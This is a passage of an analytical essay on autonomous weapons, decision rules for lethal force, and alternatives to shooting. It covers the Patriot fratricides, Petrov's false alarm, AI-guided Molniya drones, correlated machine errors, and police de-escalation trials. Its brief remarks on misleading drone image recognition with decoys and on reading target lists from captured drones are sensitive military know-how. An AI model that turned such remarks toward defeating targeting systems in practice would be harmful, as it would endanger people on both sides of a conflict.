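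However, the law permits an attack on such a person but does not require one, so a machine that held its fire would also have obeyed the law. It would have killed the girl only if its designers had programmed it to attack whenever the law allowed. The soldiers suspected her but had not recognised the radio, so there was also some doubt about what she was doing. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when they are in doubt. Under the Red Cross guidance, they should also use no more force than their military purpose needs, although some military lawyers reject that limit. If the team could have moved instead, a machine that followed the guidance would have had to leave her alone.

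Scharre's example is therefore weak evidence about robots that obey the laws of war, but good evidence against a rule of firing at every lawful target. Such a rule ignores the fact that mattered most to the soldiers, that she was a small child. Designers could add an age limit once they thought of it, but an enemy who learned of the limit could then send more children.

### Wrong inputs

A rule that accounts for every important fact can also fail when someone applies it to false information. In May 1999 a US aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, explains in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) that the intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The bomb worked as designed, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the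 wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review meant to catch such mistakes missed this one.

The US Army's Patriot missile system failed in a more complicated way during the invasion of Iraq. Its radar detects and identifies objects, and a computer helps manage the launch of missiles against them. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, describes this as automated operation that a human can override.

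On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18 jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. According to CNA's reconstruction, an early-warning aircraft was tracking them and had reported them as friendly. The Patriot system was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with those of the early-warning aircraft. The Patriot then classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile headed for the area it was defending. An operator ordered the firing units into "operate" mode. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

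Several of the mistakes that led to the launch were human. The operator gave the order without examining the track and had not been watching the information that identified the jets as friendly. Planners had not set up corridors for aircraft returning to base. Crews had not been trained to compare their radar picture with other sources. In a December 2004 Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Thomas Ricks reported that the military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries.

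The system was at fault as well as the operators, because it had been producing false alarms. In an account also held in the AI Incident Database, the reporter Robert Riggs says that operators were seeing ballistic missiles on their screens that did not exist or were really American aircraft. The system corrected only some of these errors. Riggs was in a command post when a Raytheon technician burst in, shouting at the crew not to shoot.

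A Patriot had already shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, a 2004 news release about the US investigation, attributes the misidentification to a failure of the transponder that should have identified the jet as friendly. The Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry, quoted in The Register (2004), also criticised the "wide classification criteria" that the Patriot used to recognise missiles that home in on radar. The system treated a missing reply as a sign of danger, much as soldiers do when a driver does not react to a signal he never saw.

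The introductory note to *Patriot Wars*, a report by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents, including these two, to how armed forces buy and develop software. Both accounts fit the evidence better than blaming only the operator or only the computer. The automatic launch would have been right if the object had been a missile, and the operator might have caught the mistake with better training and a system that gave fewer false alarms.

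US Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in that phase of the war, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Nine were successful attacks on ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 percent, were the shootdowns of friendly jets. The share of real threats was still far higher than in the 95 Afghan convoy and checkpoint shootings, in which none of the victims proved dangerous. The difference reflects how much easier it is to identify threats in air defence more than any advantage of machines, since a missile differs from a jet much more than a bomber's car differs from a family's.

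Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, received a false warning with far more at stake. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring satellite data for signs of an American nuclear attack. The system reported one missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had problems, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the false warning.

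A formula could have captured Petrov's main argument. Suppose the alarm had raised the chance of an attack to 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. If only 2 percent of real first strikes would begin with five missiles or fewer, but 90 percent of false alarms would show that few, the odds of an attack fall to 1 to 405, or a chance of about 0.25 percent. A rule that took account of the number of missiles would therefore also have given reason to doubt the alarm. Petrov used an idea of how a nuclear war would start, which was not built into an ordinary alarm.

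People remember Petrov because he was right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of approaching aircraft to an officer, who thought they were American bombers and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. Petrov and this officer both used background knowledge to dismiss a machine's warning, and two cases are too few to tell how often that works.

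### Opponents who learn the rule

The clouds that caused the false alarm in Petrov's satellite system were there by chance, but in war the enemy also has a reason to create conditions in which a rule fails.

In the earlier checkpoint example, 95 percent of bombers and 5 percent of harmless drivers failed to slow down at the first signal. Once bombers learn what soldiers watch for, perhaps only 2 percent of them will fail to slow down. If one car in 1,000 still carries a bomb, 100,000 cars will include 2 bombers who fail to slow down, 98 bombers who slow down, and 4,995 harmless drivers who fail to slow down. A car that doesn't slow down is now less likely than average to carry a bomb. Soldiers who keep to the old rule will stop almost no attackers and endanger as many harmless drivers as before.

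Something similar has happened to Ukraine's defences against drones. Most drones exchange radio signals with an operator, which cheap equipment can detect and jam. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a version of the Molniya, a simple plywood attack drone, that carries a camera and a computer but no control antenna, so defenders have no radio signal to detect or jam. In July 2026 Ukraine announced that it had shot one down with interceptor drones, which don't depend on jamming. By then Russia was testing another Molniya, which a person controls through a trailing glass fibre instead of by radio.

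AI drones follow rules that an opponent can learn. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that these drones usually find targets with YOLOv5, an image-recognition program that anyone can download. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian experts read one drone's unencrypted computer and saw what kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Someone who knows that list can hide the real targets or build decoys. An interview in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) discusses whether decoys can mislead AI guidance. The Russians seem aware of the risk, since according to Beskrestnov the drone that Ukraine intercepted in July had a circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover.

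Conditions can also change without any action by an opponent. Cummings gives the example of an image classifier that could recognise a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in ordinary positions but had trouble when they were at unusual angles. Vehicles lie on their sides far more often on a battlefield than on a road. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but a classifier is still most reliable on scenes like those in its training examples, and armies have few examples of the conditions they will face in the next war.

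Soldiers can also be slow to adapt, but a soldier on the spot may notice that the bombers have started to brake, while a fixed rule stays the same until somebody changes it. He can also search cars unpredictably, which makes his behaviour harder to learn. A machine could choose cars to search at random too, though it would then no longer be following a fixed rule in the strict sense.

### One error in every copy

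A soldier who misreads a scene makes the mistake at one checkpoint, whereas every machine running the same program may make the same mistake.

If 100 checkpoints each meet one unusual but harmless car a day, and soldiers wrongly fire at one such car in 100, they will fire at an average of one a day across all the checkpoints. If mistakes at different checkpoints are independent, the chance that soldiers fire at ten or more of these cars on the same day is less than one in ten million.

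If 100 copies of one machine replaced the soldiers, they could also fire wrongly in one case out of 100, but always for a shared reason, such as a kind of haze that makes ordinary cars look armoured. They would then fire at none of these cars on 99 days out of 100 and at all 100 on the other day, which still averages one a day.

For n checkpoints with an error rate of p, the typical variation in the daily number of mistakes, measured by the standard deviation, is

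√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]).

Here ρ is the correlation between mistakes at any two checkpoints. With independent mistakes (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is about 1. It rises to 3.3 when ρ is only 0.1, and to 10 when all the machines fail together.

This makes the machines hard to test. An army that tried them for 30 days would have a 74 percent chance of seeing no mistakes, and could easily conclude that they were far safer than soldiers. Second opinions also become less useful. If three soldiers each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a car, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Three copies of a program with the same error rate, looking at the same image, will all be wrong 10 percent of the time.

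The two Patriot batteries that investigators blamed for White's death may be a real example. If both radars gave the same wrong classification, the second would have seemed to confirm the first.

Soldiers can also make the same mistake together, because one bad briefing can mislead a whole platoon and every unit that follows the same drill shares its faults. Machines that share software don't always fail together, because they see different scenes from different angles. Engineers can also correct every copy of the software with one update, whereas US lessons from checkpoint shootings in Iraq had hardly reached units in Afghanistan years later. But an update helps only if somebody notices the mistake, and every machine may have fired before anyone does.

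### Keeping the rules and still crashing

In his 2018 report for CNA, Larry Lewis used early self-driving cars to make a different criticism of rules. He cited a 2015 study by Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, who found that self-driving cars were about five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash. The self-driving cars were not at fault in any of their crashes. They followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate other drivers' mistakes.

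Lewis also describes a self-driving bus that had an accident on its first day in service, in November 2017. A taxi in front of the bus stopped, so the bus stopped too, and the taxi then reversed into it. The bus had followed the rules, but its software had no good response to a driver behaving badly.

He argues that autonomous weapons could fail in the same way, by complying with the laws of war in every attack but still killing civilians whom extra precautions would have saved. He therefore wants designers to treat the law as a minimum and add precautions drawn from military experience, such as checking again for civilians. Human soldiers can fail this way too. The investigating officer found that the soldiers who killed Ali Salem Gaber had followed their rules of engagement.

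The crash statistics were weaker than Lewis's summary suggests. The cars in the Michigan study drove only about 1.2 million miles. Schoettle and Sivak warned that, with so few crashes, they could not rule out that self-driving cars were actually safer than conventional cars.

Later results strongly favour driverless cars. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the self-driving company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison covers only the parts of four US cities where Waymo operated, and it counts injuries rather than all crashes, so it does not directly reverse the 2015 finding. But it is much better evidence than 1.2 million miles could provide, and the early crash rate is no longer a good argument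 against autonomy in general.

Weapons operate in nearly the opposite conditions from Waymo's cars. Waymo's engineers had plenty of evidence to learn from. The cars recorded their surroundings, and police reports and insurance claims supplied independent evidence of what had happened. The engineers could also test the cars on the same streets for years, among drivers who were mostly trying not to hit them.

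### Autonomous weapons that have killed

It is hard to say which autonomous weapon first killed someone. The Patriot that shot down White's jet in 2003 selected its target and fired without further human action once the operator had put it into operate mode. If that makes a weapon autonomous, the Patriot was working as one, although CNA calls its functions automated rather than autonomous.

A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces of Libya's Tripoli government had used weapons including the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone, though many news articles said so.

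The claim about Ukraine is more specific. It first appeared in New Scientist on 10 June 2026 (Oxford Internet Institute, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, 2026). Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that a swarm of ten drones had attacked Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without any human decision. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the deaths at two or more and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

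This account comes from one man, who makes drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially Ukraine does not use weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The test is plausible given what such drones can now do, but a single source with a stake in the claim is not enough to establish how the weapon behaved or whom it killed.

An attack in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The detailed account comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August. As The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises it, the operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to choose its final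 target itself. It had learned to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching them.

Investigators had several reasons to think the drone was autonomous. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The wrecks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and one held images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the remains of two such drones, but the article does not show what was left of the one used in the fatal attack. Most of the evidence also comes from one side in the war.

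Many outlets carried the story, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), but their reports relied on the same investigation and add little independent support. Beskrestnov's interview about how the AI Molniyas worked is a more useful check, because he gave it on 7 July, the day after the attack and seven weeks before the investigation appeared. The foreword to *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026), a Norwegian Refugee Council report, says only that a drone "apparently" selected a target without human oversight in at least one documented case.

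Humans chose the petrol station and the drone then flew badly, so the deaths don't show that it mistook people for a target. A human pilot might have hit the same building, or might have reached the tanks and caused a larger explosion. But a pilot watching the video could also have seen people sheltering nearby and turned away. None of these accounts describes the drone as looking for people, and if it wasn't, its rule didn't take their presence into account.

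### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

An error rate for these weapons would be the number of wrongful attacks divided by the number of times a weapon could have made one. Nobody outside the armed forces knows either number, and the armed forces may not either.

The number of drones is unclear. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, while Euromaidan Press reports that Russia launches up to ten a day towards Zaporizhzhia. Neither figure shows how many carried AI. Which attacks were autonomous is also hard to tell. The Bumblebee drones that one Ukrainian brigade uses can work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua, so the wreckage of one would not show whether a pilot or the software chose the target. In many other drones, the software only follows a target that an operator has picked.

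A drone that sends back no data also leaves little evidence of what its sensors detected. Gerald Mako, who wrote the Small Wars Journal article, points out that there may be no operator logs or video to examine, and the explosion may destroy the onboard computer. Investigators are likely to examine an attack on a petrol station in a city, but they will seldom find out whether a soldier killed by a drone in a field was trying to surrender.

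Someone must also decide what counts as an error. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had hit the propane tanks, its designers would presumably have recorded a success, but the people at the petrol station would have disagreed. A lawyer would first need to know whether the tanks were a lawful target.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks fewer than one in 1,000 of the harmless people it encounters, an army would need records of about 3,000 such encounters without a single wrongful attack. A weapon that wrongly attacked one in 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.999^3,000) of producing that record. The encounters would also have to be independent and typical of real use. If all 3,000 took place in a week of clear weather, the army would learn almost nothing about how the weapon performs in haze.

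### What better sensors cannot fix

Some of these failures have technical remedies. A reliable link between the Patriot and the early-warning aircraft could have saved White. Ground radar gave Petrov a check on his satellites because it worked on a different principle. Similarly, machines with different sensors and separately written software would be less likely to fail together. New training data can help when an opponent changes tactics, if someone finds out which cars really carried bombs.

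The case of the girl with the goats is different because a better sensor would have identified her radio at once and removed the doubt that protected her. In the threshold formula, the expected harm of firing is (1 − p) × H, which falls to zero when p reaches 1, so killing a real scout counts as no harm, even if she is six years old. Designers could add a value for her life, but if the only alternative were to let her guide an attack on several soldiers, the result might still favour shooting. The result changes decisively only when the options include something else, such as moving to another ridge.

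With better steering, the Zaporizhzhia drone would have flown past the building to the propane tanks. It could have avoided harming the people nearby only by detecting them and diverting to a harmless location.

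## How people find options other than shooting

Suppose soldiers have watched a car ignore two signals and correctly estimate a 27 percent chance that it carries a bomb. As in the earlier example, a wrongful shooting kills 3 people, a bomber who gets through kills 10, and firing always stops him. The expected number of deaths is 0.73 × 3, or about 2.2, if the soldiers fire and 0.27 × 10, or 2.7, if they don't. Firing is slightly better, even though 73 percent of such cars are harmless.

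A different formula cannot reduce this loss if it uses the same cues and also gives 27 percent. Only new information that distinguished the bombers from the other drivers in this group would help, and the soldiers have a few seconds to get it.

A barrier that the soldiers could raise would prevent nine-tenths of the harm a bomber would do, but some cars would crash into it, causing 0.1 deaths on average whether or not the driver is a bomber. The expected loss would fall to 0.27 × 1 + 0.1, or 0.37 lives, about a sixth of the loss from firing. To do as well by prediction alone, the soldiers would need one more sign that correctly classified about 92 percent of bombers and 92 percent of harmless drivers.

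The barrier also makes the estimate itself less important. Let e be the share of a bomber's harm that the barrier prevents and c its cost. Raising it is better than holding fire when

p > c / (e × A),

which is 1.1 percent here, and better than firing when

p < (H − c) / (H + (1 − e) × A),

which is 72.5 percent. Two soldiers who put the chance of a bomb at 5 and 60 percent would both raise the barrier. Without it, one would hold fire and the other would shoot.

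An alternative doesn't have to be very good to be worth having. At 27 percent, a barrier that prevented only a quarter of the harm would be slightly better than firing. But someone has to think of the alternative and, in this case, install it before the car arrives.

### How experienced people choose quickly

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied people who make urgent decisions with lives at stake. They interviewed 26 firefighters, who had 23 years of experience on average, each about a difficult fire where he had been in command. They identified 156 points in these accounts where the commander could have done something else. They found any sign that he had compared two or more options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At more than 80 percent, he had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works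 in it.

Most commanders did not think they had chosen among alternatives. The questions probably didn't create this result, because the interviewers looked first for evidence that commanders had deliberately compared options and asked about other ways of deciding only when they found none.

*Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008) explains how a fire commander can judge an option without comparing it with another. The commander imagines carrying it out. If he expects it to work, he goes ahead. If it almost works, he adjusts it, and if that fails he considers the next most typical action. He takes the first workable option, which may not be the best one. This makes sense because fires grow so fast that making a good decision quickly is often better than taking longer to make an excellent one.

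The method depends on which action comes to mind first. A commander with 23 years of experience has seen many kinds of response succeed, but a checkpoint gunner is usually junior and may have practised shooting far more than anything else. Police training has a similar bias. *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) cites surveys in which US academies spent many more hours on firearms, defensive tactics and patrol procedures than on communication, de-escalation or nonlethal force.

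If a soldier thinks of shooting first, imagining the result may not lead him to reject it. He asks whether firing will stop the car, and it probably will, so he has no reason to ask whether something milder would stop it too.

The firefighters' accounts relied on memory, and the researchers wanted to describe decisions rather than evaluate them. The accounts are good evidence that experts can act without comparing options, but weaker evidence that the experts missed nothing.

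### Why people miss good options

People overlook options even when nobody is rushing them. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* describes experiments in which students rarely thought of all the actions worth considering in a realistic problem. Substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of their ideas. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) reports that people also missed options when they had plenty of time, and that researchers have found similar gaps among expert car mechanics and experienced chess players.

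Del Missier and his colleagues asked 141 students to list options for three problems, with six minutes for each: a city's parking shortage, a charity's lack of money and energy use at home. Students who listed more options had a better best option, but their options were worse on average. The number of options depended mainly on a general ability to come up with ideas, such as different uses for a brick. Tests of memory and intelligence predicted the number much less well.

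A long list of options is therefore useful to someone who has time to sort it. Del Missier and colleagues also describe a study of handball players who had to decide very quickly. Their first ideas tended to be the best, and players who thought of more options made worse choices. This suggests making the long list beforehand, when planners have time to discard the weak ideas, and training soldiers in the few that remain.

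Time pressure also makes it harder to use a careful method. Klein and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had learned systematic ways of deciding made better choices when they had enough time, but not under tight time limits. None of these experiments put anyone in danger, so they don't show how many options a frightened soldier considers.

### Purpose, time and other people

People can find more options by starting from the purpose instead of the threat. Soldiers who ask only whether a driver is an attacker are left choosing between shooting and not shooting. If they ask how to keep a bomb away from people, they might also think of putting up a barrier, moving behind concrete, stopping traffic further out or closing the road.

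Decision researchers have tested this approach on ordinary choices. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, used five studies of important personal decisions to examine how well people create alternatives and which prompts help. Siebert (2016), in *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?*, found that experience and reminders of their objectives both helped people create alternatives. Planners can use such prompts when they design a checkpoint, because they have time that a gunner watching a car usually lacks.

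Distance can give the gunner more time. A car at 50 miles per hour covers 100 metres in 4.5 seconds and 300 metres in about 13. If speed bumps slow it to 15 miles per hour, the last 100 metres take 15 seconds. The National Consensus Policy applies the same idea to policing, defining de-escalation partly as making a threat less immediate so that officers gain time, options and resources.

Tactical patience means delaying force, when the danger allows, to learn more or let the situation change. Suppose the soldiers facing the 27 percent risk have no barrier but wait two seconds for another sign. The sign correctly classifies 80 percent of bombers and 80 percent of harmless drivers, but firing later stops only nine bombers in ten. If the soldiers fire only when the sign points to a bomber, the expected loss falls from 2.2 lives to 1.2. If they learn nothing in those two seconds and fire anyway,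 the expected loss rises to about 2.5. Waiting is worthwhile only if the soldiers can use the extra time to learn or do something useful.

Sometimes the quickest way for soldiers to learn more about a possible threat is to ask local partners. On 12 February 2010, after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, US snipers saw a man in a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. He climbed out, still carrying it, and they shot him dead. Afghan police with the sniper team realised only after the shooting that he was a local farmer. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than operations by international forces alone. This may be because local forces find it easier to tell a threat from normal behaviour, but commanders may also have chosen different missions for them.

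Asking for information helps, however, only if the person who answers knows the facts. CNA recounts that in Nasiriyah in March 2003, American pilots were told there were no friendly forces north of a bridge, but a company of US Marines had already crossed it. The aircraft attacked at least eight times, and US fire killed at least ten Marines.

### The crowd in Najaf

In early April 2003, soldiers of the US 101st Airborne Division were on their way to meet a leading Shia cleric in Najaf, who had agreed to see them and asked them to protect his home. The Ali Mosque, one of the holiest places in Shia Islam, was on the same street. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that about 200 civilians blocked the convoy, shouting in Arabic and waving the soldiers away. The crowd apparently thought the troops were heading for the mosque.

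Lieutenant Colonel Chris Hughes, who was in command, believed that a single shot in the air could start a massacre. He ordered his soldiers to smile, stop pointing their weapons at the crowd and go down on one knee. When the crowd grew calmer, he ordered the soldiers to withdraw. CBS News points out that he could have forced his way through, but Hughes saw preserving the mosque as the strategic victory.

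The checkpoint drill would have been a poor guide here. In the drill, a warning shot is a milder step than shooting at someone, but in this crowd the warning shot was the main danger. Hughes also changed what the crowd could see of the soldiers' intentions, while the drill is mainly a way to test the intentions of the person approaching.

This is a good example of discretion producing an option that no one had listed. But it is a single case that people remember because it went well, and there is no matching record of officers who told their soldiers to kneel and then lost some of them. The crowd seems to have misunderstood the soldiers rather than planned to attack them, so the same gesture might have been disastrous in an ambush. Hughes could also withdraw without defeating his purpose, while a unit sent to rescue someone on that street would have had a harder choice.

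### Planning alternatives in Afghanistan

The best military evidence about alternatives comes from decisions made hours or days before anyone had to fire. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk in western Afghanistan killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. General McChrystal, who took command soon afterwards, made protecting civilians a priority, and planners began looking for other ways to carry out each operation.

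CNA gives examples in which planners considered positioning troops differently, or putting snipers in key places beforehand, so that a unit in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Snipers still use lethal force, but a single bullet is much less likely than a bomb to kill civilians nearby.

They also put more effort into studying the pattern of life, the normal activity of a place. If soldiers know that people cut grass on a ridge every morning, figures bending and digging there are much weaker evidence of an attack. This knowledge improves the estimate of the threat, whereas moving to a new position adds an option. It might have helped the soldiers in Kunar who mistook five girls for fighters, if the girls went there regularly and somebody had recorded it.

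Training also changed. Before 2009, it was often a briefing by military lawyers on the law and the rules of engagement, which some units found inadequate. Later courses had soldiers practise warning procedures and tactical patience, and work through real incidents. Every US soldier going to Afghanistan received a handbook based on past cases.

Larry Lewis, who wrote both analyses, concludes that casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell over time, with no apparent harm to the mission and no increase in the force's own casualties. In some settings, missions became more effective. He says a key reason, besides better guidance and training, was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment.

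That explanation is plausible, but the evidence can't separate it from other explanations. New orders, training, equipment and leadership arrived together, and no units carried on as before to provide a comparison. There is also no reliable baseline from before 2009, and the fall was uneven, as the flat checkpoint figures for that year showed. "No apparent cost" means that Lewis found none in the available data, which could have missed a small one. Still, if holding back had led to many more soldiers' deaths, they should have shown up in the force's own casualty records, which armies keep more carefully than records of civilian deaths.

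Some orders inadvertently took away nonlethal options. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis doesn't specify which orders or options these were. But if a commander tried to prevent lethal force by banning soldiers from firing anything towards a vehicle without approval, the ban could cover warning flares as well as bullets. Soldiers would then have fewer steps left before lethal force.

### Lasers, flares and other warning tools

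A laser dazzler is a bright light that can catch a driver's attention or make it hard for him to see ahead. A pen flare is a small flare that a soldier fires by hand. Both give a driver another chance to stop and the soldiers more time to judge him. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that such tools calmed situations and averted the need for deadly force, but not how often.

Military forces often had very few effective means of their own for calming a violent situation, and soldiers did not always use the warning tools they had. Later in the Iraq war, the coalition's headquarters identified the lack of nonlethal equipment and poor training in its use as key weaknesses, so the lasers that the army tested there in 2006 had not solved the problem. The same analysis recommends nonlethal ammunition that works at medium range and more thought about how people perceive a dazzler's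 colour.

Other equipment helps soldiers wait by improving what they see. A sniper's sight or another long-range optic can show whether someone is carrying a rifle or a long-handled tool. It can also show soldiers that they don't need to stop a car.

Dazzlers can also cause harm. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a light that only dazzles at 200 metres can be up to about 100 times as intense at 20 metres, where it may injure an eye. A 1995 treaty protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not every laser that could injure someone by accident. A dazzled driver may also crash, or swerve in a way that looks like an attack. In the formula, these harms belong in c, the downside of using the alternative, and an army that counts only the shootings it avoided will underestimate them.

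### What police training changed

Police departments have randomised trials, which armies mostly lack. Engel and Cherkauskas found eight studies that measured what officers did on duty after de-escalation training and compared those officers with a suitable group. Six were randomised, and the other two, in Camden and Cincinnati, used less rigorous comparisons.

| Place | Training | Officers | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
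|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Situational Decision-making | 2,070 | −23% | – | −48% |
| Indianapolis | ICAT | 1,563 | −20% | −25% | no clear change |
| Louisville | ICAT | 1,049 | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Camden County, New Jersey | ICAT | 432 | −40% | – | – |
| Cincinnati | Local course based on ICAT | 893 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | Tact, Tactics and Trust | 451 | no clear change | – | – |
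| Virginia Beach | Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | no clear change | – | – |
| Tempe | PATROL | 216 | no clear change | −58% | no clear change |

A dash means the study did not measure the outcome. The Chicago injury figure is based on days off after on-duty injuries, which can have causes other than force.

Integrating Communications, Assessment and Tactics (ICAT) is a course for police encounters with people who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. The Police Executive Research Forum, a US police research organisation, developed it in 2016. Officers learn to recognise a crisis, communicate, use distance and cover, and use a decision model to keep reassessing the situation. They then practise in staged scenarios. In Louisville the course took 16 hours.

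The Louisville researchers trained the city's police divisions at different times, in a random order. This let them compare trained officers with officers in divisions still waiting for the course, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*. A citywide drop in force caused by lower crime would have appeared in both groups. The data ran from January 2018 to April 2020.

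This is the strongest evidence in favour of ICAT, but it gives little indication of how long the effect lasted, because no comparison group remained once the last division had finished the course. The National Policing Institute's *LMPD ICAT Evaluation Initial Findings Report* (2022) describes the force data as anonymised and aggregate, so the main results don't show which officers changed. Robin Engel also led the Louisville trial, so she is reviewing her own work in the 2026 paper, although that paper includes the Cincinnati study, in which her team did not find an effect.

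A second trial, in Indianapolis, supports the Louisville result. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) reports that an eight-hour version reduced the number of people subjected to force and the number injured, and that a drop in arrests did not fully explain the reductions. Many of the improvements in officers' attitudes faded. Officers were more likely to keep using the skills if colleagues and supervisors supported them, but supervisors did little to reinforce the training.

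Police use of force in Camden fell by 40 percent compared with 36 other large New Jersey departments. But an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect of the training on serious force, so other changes in the department may explain part of the fall.

The four studies that found no clear reduction should also count as evidence. They covered fewer officers than the three largest trials, which all found a reduction, so some may have been too small to detect a real effect. The Cincinnati result is harder to explain, because the study covered 893 officers and used a course based on ICAT. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that spreading the sessions over a long period may have weakened the training.

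The studies also measured force differently. All four that found a reduction used reports from the police. In Tempe and Virginia Beach, researchers watched body-camera footage and found that trained officers used the skills more, but force did not clearly fall overall. Training may have changed how some officers describe an encounter as well as how they behave. Changes in reporting are unlikely to fully explain the reduction in Louisville, where officers' own injuries also fell and officers had little reason to hide them.

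The Chicago course described in *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2025) taught officers to question their first reading of a situation. An officer who sees something glint in a shouting man's hand might think it is a gun. The course trained officers to consider that it might be a phone or a bottle, and to look for facts that would prove them wrong. In later tests, trained officers thought of more explanations for people's behaviour and remembered more evidence against their first assumptions.

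Over the next four months, the trained officers used nonlethal force 23 percent less than untrained officers and made 23 percent fewer arrests for minor offenses such as disorderly conduct. They were just as active in other ways, including recovering guns. The effect on force seems to have faded later in the year, though the estimates are too imprecise to show when. The course cost at most $864 per officer, and the researchers estimated that fewer injuries saved $1,062.

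Neither result shows that training prevents deaths. The 2,070 Chicago officers were involved in only 20 incidents of lethal force in the year after the course, which Dube and colleagues say is too few to detect an effect. If the training had halved such incidents, two equal groups might have had 13 and 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. Nobody has shown for these courses that fewer fights lead to fewer shootings, though it is reasonable to expect.

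Rules about shooting have been studied for longer than training has. Research going back to the late 1970s has linked stricter police policies to substantially fewer shootings, with no loss of officer safety. Departments that require officers to file a report when they draw or point a gun also have fewer shootings. Most of this evidence is correlational, and a chief who adopts a strict policy may change other things as well. But unlike the training trials, these studies look at shootings directly.

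Officers still seem reluctant to step back from an encounter, one of the simplest alternatives to shooting. In more than 1,300 use-of-force reports from Oklahoma City, supervisors recorded some kind of de-escalation in nearly 90 percent of incidents. Officers often talked from a safe position but rarely moved away or disengaged, usually because doing so seemed inappropriate. The reports cover only encounters that ended in force, so they leave out every case in which stepping back avoided it.

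### When a nonlethal weapon adds force

Critics of nonlethal weapons worry that officers will use them on people they would otherwise have talked to. In the barrier example, the soldiers should let the car pass if the chance of a bomb is below 1.1 percent, because raising the barrier would endanger the driver for almost no benefit. Any nonlethal weapon has a level of risk below which it should not be used, and that level should be higher for weapons that do more harm.

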